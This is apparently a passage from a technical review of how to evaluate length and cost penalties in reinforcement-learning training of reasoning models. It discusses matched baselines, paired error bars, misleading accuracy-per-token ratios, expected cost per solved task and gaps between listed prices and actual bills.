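Methods being compared should share the same base model, training problems, number of training steps and output cap. GR3's main comparison did not do this, because it used released models that other groups had trained in their own ways. The cap is especially important to match, because LACONIC's 4,000-token cap shortened answers even without a cost term.

Some of the published differences between length penalties may come from the rest of the training. In the DLER study, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several length penalties, using the same improved RL procedure for each. The penalties moved the model along a single accuracy–length curve, and none raised it above that curve. Plain truncation did about as well as, or better than, more complicated rewards such as L1-Max and LASER.

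The comparison also needs a run without the token penalty, to separate its effect from that of RL. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with their token penalty. Its accuracy rose from 40.7% to 42.3%, and its answers became 66% shorter, falling from 5,890 tokens to 2,023. Ordinary GRPO, which has no such penalty, reached the same accuracy with 4,461 tokens. Adding the penalty therefore shortened answers by 55% compared with ordinary GRPO but did not improve accuracy further.

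Each method should be tested at several cost weights. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) shows what an evaluation misses when it uses only one weight. It compares rewards on one 1.5-billion-parameter model, with results averaged over six benchmarks. The rewards in the last four rows combine a score for individual reasoning steps with the reward for a correct answer.

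| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens | Accuracy per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no RL | 42.3 | 9,988 | 4.2 |
| Correctness, penalty on whole answer | 42.6 | 5,146 | 8.3 |
| With step scores, no length penalty | 45.7 | 6,613 | 6.9 |
| With step scores, fixed penalty per step | 42.7 | 2,930 | 14.6 |
| With step scores, uniform penalty | 46.3 | 5,499 | 8.4 |
| With step scores, adaptive penalty | 46.5 | 4,367 | 10.6 |

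The adaptive penalty, the paper's own method, clearly beats the uniform one, with slightly higher accuracy and 21% fewer tokens. It doesn't clearly beat the fixed penalty, which was 3.8 points less accurate but used a third fewer tokens. Testing each penalty at three or four strengths would show whether a stronger adaptive penalty can match the fixed penalty's 2,930 tokens with accuracy above 42.7%.

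An operator can already reach any point on the straight line between two methods by splitting queries randomly between them, as with the two models in the energy study. To be useful, a new method therefore has to lie above the lines between existing methods.

### Error bars

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) gives a good example of how to handle repeated runs. Moon fixed the analysis in advance and ran Claude Sonnet 5 on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME five times at each of two settings. To get error bars, Moon redrew the 30 problems at random 10,000 times, keeping the five calls for each problem together. Five attempts at one problem provide less information than one attempt at each of five problems, so treating them as equivalent would make the error bars too narrow.

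At one of the two settings, the model was right on 91.3% of 150 calls, with a 95% interval from 81.3% to 98.7%, which is wide for that many calls. The interval for the difference in accuracy between the settings was much narrower, from −2.7 to +4.7 points, because the model attempted the same problems at both. A study of cost penalties should report this paired difference as well as the separate scores.

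The cost result suggests that small savings should be interpreted cautiously. One setting requested high effort and the other left effort unspecified, but the two should have behaved alike because high was the documented default. The explicit setting still cost 15% more on average, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. Moon's queue always placed the explicit request first, which may have contributed to the difference. Randomising the order would have ruled that out.

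To measure how much a result depends on chance during training, researchers have to repeat the training with different random seeds. Repeated answers from one trained model don't capture this variation. Retraining at every cost weight takes a lot of compute, but two or three repeats at one weight would show whether a two-point difference between methods is larger than the variation between training runs.

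### Difficulty and unfamiliar tasks

Evaluations should report average results alongside separate results for easy and hard problems, with difficulty based on how well the starting model did on them. StartLux-Decision's accuracy held steady on ordinary questions but fell on those that had needed the longest reasoning.

The test should also include tasks unlike the training problems. Zeng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on four sets of science, law and general-knowledge questions. One version of their penalty cut the average answer from 4,401 tokens to 935, while accuracy rose from 59.6% to 60.6%. Another version cut the average to 1,179 tokens, but accuracy fell to 57.7%. These results are encouraging, but all four sets are multiple-choice exams, which are much more like competition mathematics than like conversation or an agent's work.

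### Why one-number scores mislead

Some researchers reduce accuracy and cost to a single ratio. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos and measured its "token efficiency" as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}}{\text{generated tokens}} \times 1{,}000.$$

Accuracy per thousand tokens can rank a less accurate model higher. A model that scores 30% with 1,000 tokens gets 30, while one that scores 60% with 3,000 tokens gets 20, despite answering twice as many questions correctly. A model that guessed at random on a four-option test, using a single token, would score about 25% and get 25,000.

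The same thing happens with real models. On the 2024 AIME, the fixed per-step penalty in the table above gave 25.2% accuracy, less than the original model, with 3,264 tokens. The adaptive penalty gave 34.0% with 4,915 tokens. The fixed penalty still has the higher ratio, at 7.7 against 6.9. Zeng and colleagues include a clearer case, in which the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model skipped its reasoning. It scored 10.3% on average and solved nothing on two of the four tests, but its ratio was 8.9. When it reasoned normally, it scored 40.7% and its ratio was 6.9.

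CARE reports accuracy and length separately as well, so its conclusions don't depend on the ratio. Its model was more accurate than the main baseline and wrote shorter answers. Near the end of training, its accuracy reward was about 0.70, compared with about 0.67 for the baseline, so most of the large difference in token efficiency came from length.

*Shorter but not Worse* (2025) uses a gentler score, which reduces accuracy $a$ by a factor that depends on length:

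$$a \cdot \exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}\right).$$

The ranking now depends on the chosen $\gamma$ and on the range of lengths. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the range runs from the shortest average length in the comparison to the longest. With only the two models from the first example, the 30% model scores 30 and the 60% model scores 22. Adding a third model that averages 9,000 tokens raises the 60% model's score to 47 and puts it in the lead, although neither of the first two models has changed.

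Accuracy at equal cost, or cost at equal accuracy, is much easier to interpret. If a single number is necessary, researchers can report the training objective, average quality minus λ times average cost, as long as they state λ. They can also report the value of λ at which two models tie. The 60% model gains 0.30 correct answers for 2,000 extra tokens, so it is the better choice for anyone who values a token at less than 0.00015 of a correct answer. Using the averages in the table, the adaptive and fixed penalties tie when λ is about 0.000026. For models trained on human preference, researchers can report the length-controlled win rate instead of accuracy, along with the token count.

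### Expected cost per solved task

Accuracy per token has one legitimate use, when a user can recognise a wrong answer and retries independently until one is right. If an attempt uses $c$ tokens on average and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost per solved task in tokens, $E$, satisfies $E = c + (1-p)E$, which gives $E = c/p$. Accuracy per token is the reciprocal, $p/c$, so it ranks models correctly under these assumptions.

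A model that costs 1.0 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs 1.25 per solved task. One that costs 0.7 per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time costs 1.40 per solved task, which is 12% more even though each attempt is 30% cheaper. To match the first model, the second would need to succeed at least 56% of the time. In general, a penalty on inference cost lowers the cost per solved task only if it reduces the cost per attempt by a larger proportion than it reduces the success rate.

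Moon reports the cost per correct answer for several commercial models. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of the 30 problems at an average of 2.3 cents per problem, or 2.5 cents per correct answer. Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at an average of 21.6 cents. Fable's cost per correct answer is nearly nine times Terra's, but this comparison is fair only for someone who can check the answers.

When users can't detect errors, the expected cost of a request is $c + (1-p)\ell$, where $\ell$ is the loss from a wrong answer. The two models in the example tie when $\ell$ is 1, the price of one attempt by the better model. When $\ell$ is 10, the expected cost is 3.0 for the better model and 5.7 for the cheaper one. Checking answers also takes effort. If each check costs 0.5, the cost per solution rises to 1.88 for the better model and 2.40 for the cheaper one. The gap widens because the less reliable model needs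 more checks.

Attempts at the same problem are rarely independent. With effort unstated, Sonnet 5 got one AIME problem wrong on all five calls. If every problem had the same average failure rate of 8.7%, the model would fail all five calls on at least one of the 30 problems in only about one experiment out of 7,000. Some problems are much harder for the model than others, which makes retrying more expensive than $c/p$. If a model solves half its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its average success rate is 50%, but it needs an average of 5.6 attempts per problem instead of 2. Retries never end on a problem the model can't solve, so a practical evaluation would limit the number of attempts and report the total cost and the share of tasks still unsolved.

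Agents add another difficulty because a failed attempt may already have changed files or sent messages. The next attempt then starts from a worse position unless someone pays to restore the original state.

### Listed prices and actual bills

The cost per attempt has to be measured, because listed prices predict it poorly. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on twelve kinds of task, including mathematics, science questions, coding and agent work. In 32% of comparisons between two models, the one with the lower listed price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 80% lower than GPT-5.4's, but its total cost was 38% higher.

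In the largest reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5, despite its lower listed price. An earlier version of the study, which had nine tasks and used GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.4, reports that the two models cost $219 and $8 on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions. Haiku ran with its thinking mode off, so this was partly a comparison between reasoning and not reasoning. Among models that all reasoned, the largest reversal the researchers highlight was a factor of 6.2. The researchers analysed cost separately from accuracy, so models that cost less may also have given worse answers.

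Most reversals came from differences in how many thinking tokens the models used. On one AIME problem, GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, and both answered correctly. When Chen and colleagues excluded the cost of thinking tokens, the average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8. In the larger version of the study, the number of turns an agent takes was another major cause. The thinking-token results support training models to reason briefly, because shorter reasoning reduces the largest hidden cost.

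The ranking of models by cost changed from task to task. GPT-5.2 cost less than Claude Opus 4.6 on the AIME problems ($6.19 against $9.45) but more on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions ($68.67 against $41.23). A customer therefore can't multiply a saving measured on mathematics by a token price and expect the result to hold for other work.

Inference cost also varies when the same model is given the same problem repeatedly. The researchers sent 60 AIME problems to three models six times each. On average, the longest run of a problem used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest, and in the most extreme case it used 9.7 times as many. The standard deviation of the token count for a given problem averaged 29% of its mean.

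That figure gives a rough idea of how large a reduction in length has to be before a small test can detect it. If two models answer 30 problems of similar length once each, chance alone can make their average lengths differ by about 15% either way. With 16 runs per problem, the margin shrinks to about 4%. Both margins would be wider if a few very long answers dominated the total. Many papers on length penalties report reductions of 50% or more, which are far too large to be noise of this kind, but a reduction of 5% or 10% on a single run of the AIME could easily be noise.

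### How the published tests measure up

Most tests of length penalties use models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and competition mathematics. *Apriel-Reasoner* is an exception because its developers applied their penalty in training on five kinds of task. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) is another, and includes a test of whether a 7-billion-parameter model can spot plot holes in stories. In that test, adding a length penalty to RL cut average output from 115 tokens to 17 and raised accuracy from 88.7% to 91.9%. The researchers report the spread across runs and expect the penalty to be harder to balance in long-form writing.

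There is less evidence on human preference. The best available comes from GR3's chat experiments, which used language models as judges. For agents, DeepSeek and Reflection AI have published curves for large models at several effort levels, but neither has published a curve for a matching model trained without a cost term.

Few papers measure hardware cost, although a reasonable estimate takes little work. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how fast one Nvidia H200 processes prompts and generates answers, then uses those speeds and a rental price of $3.49 an hour to convert each run's tokens into dollars. It adds the fees for any outside models the main model calls as tools. Any group that reports token counts could do the same, provided it measures the speeds at a realistic number of simultaneous users.

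*On the Token Value Inequality* compares small models with commercial services, and the comparison shows how an output cap can distort results. Zeng and colleagues argue that their trained models match or beat some much larger ones when all use about 2,000 tokens. The averages below cover four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
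| GPT-5.4 Mini | 69.6 | 987 | 36.7 | 1,714 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3 | 1,221 | 20.0 | 1,907 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.4 | 1,586 | 10.0 | 2,020 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.0 | 1,649 | 0.0 | 2,048 |
| Qwen 4B, original | 62.4 | 6,132 | 30.0 | 7,683 |
| Qwen 4B, penalty in the reward | 62.3 | 2,026 | 30.0 | 2,532 |

Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, solved none of the AIME problems and averaged exactly 2,048 tokens, most likely because a 2,048-token limit cut off every answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2,020, which suggests that the limit stopped most of its answers too. The small Qwen models could write up to 8,192 tokens, and the trained one averaged 2,532 on the AIME, more than the lower limit would have allowed. The table is therefore weak evidence of how well the larger models reason when they can finish. Even so, GPT-5.4 Mini was more accurate than the trained Qwen with half the tokens.

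The comparison with the original Qwen is fairer, since both versions had the same token limit. But the original averaged 7,683 tokens on the AIME, so the limit probably cut off many of its attempts and lowered its score. A higher limit might have revealed that the penalty caused some loss of accuracy.

Counting tokens also hides the small model's main advantage, which is that a token from a 4-billion-parameter model costs far less than one from a large commercial model. Zeng and colleagues put their model's cost at about 1/150 of Sonnet's on the general-knowledge questions. A plot of accuracy against cost in dollars, with each service tested at all its effort settings, would be a better basis for their argument.

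### Cost per task for deployed models

Independent testers now publish the cost of completing whole tasks as well as the price of tokens. In *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, Artificial Analysis defines cost per task as the weighted average cost in dollars of a task in its Intelligence Index. The current index combines nine sets of tests in office work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm runs each test between one and five times.

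Cost-per-task figures are useful to customers, but they reflect token prices as well as the number of tokens a model generates. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon cost $6.44 per task at its highest effort setting in November, 17% less than the $7.76 for Gemini 4 Carbon, and scored one point higher. Neon generated about 15% more output tokens than Carbon and was cheaper only because Google charged 25% less per token. It also finished in about 21 minutes instead of 36, because it generated tokens nearly twice as fast. The comparison uses Carbon's standard price, but Google was selling Carbon at half price until the end of the month, which would have lowered its cost to about $3.88 per task, well below Neon's.

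Comparing models by output tokens alone can show the wrong one as cheaper, because the price of cached input also affects cost. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task, down from $1.05 for GPT-6 Sol, while using roughly 10–30% more output tokens. OpenAI did not change its prices for output or new input, but it halved the price of cached input. The saving must have come from cheaper cached input and perhaps less input overall.

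Lower token prices alone can explain a lower cost per task, as they could for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Sol level with GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's prices are a fifth of Astra's for new input and output, and a tenth for cached input. If both models used the same tokens, Sol would cost between 10% and 20% as much, so the 15% figure is not evidence that Sol uses fewer tokens. The same article plots scores against cost and against output tokens separately. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have the best scores for their cost, but no Meta model is among the best for its output tokens.

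Costs per task are also hard to compare over time because the tests change. In June, the highest figure Artificial Analysis (2026) listed was $3.25 per task, for Claude Fable 5. The November figures for the two Gemini models are about twice that, but in late October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or upgraded many of the tests, adding coding tasks from real projects and scientific work in a command-line environment. The higher figures may reflect longer tasks as much as more expensive models.

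None of these numbers can isolate the effect of a training objective. Between releases, a company may change a model's size, training data, serving hardware, prices and effort settings, and it rarely publishes the reward it used. In coding tests, the software around the model also differs. Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 had nearly the same score, but Neon cost $6.86 per task in Google's own coding tool, while Claude Fable 5.2 cost $15.47 in Anthropic's. Isolating the objective's effect would require training two versions of one model, with and without the cost term, and testing both at the same prices, with the same software and effort setting.
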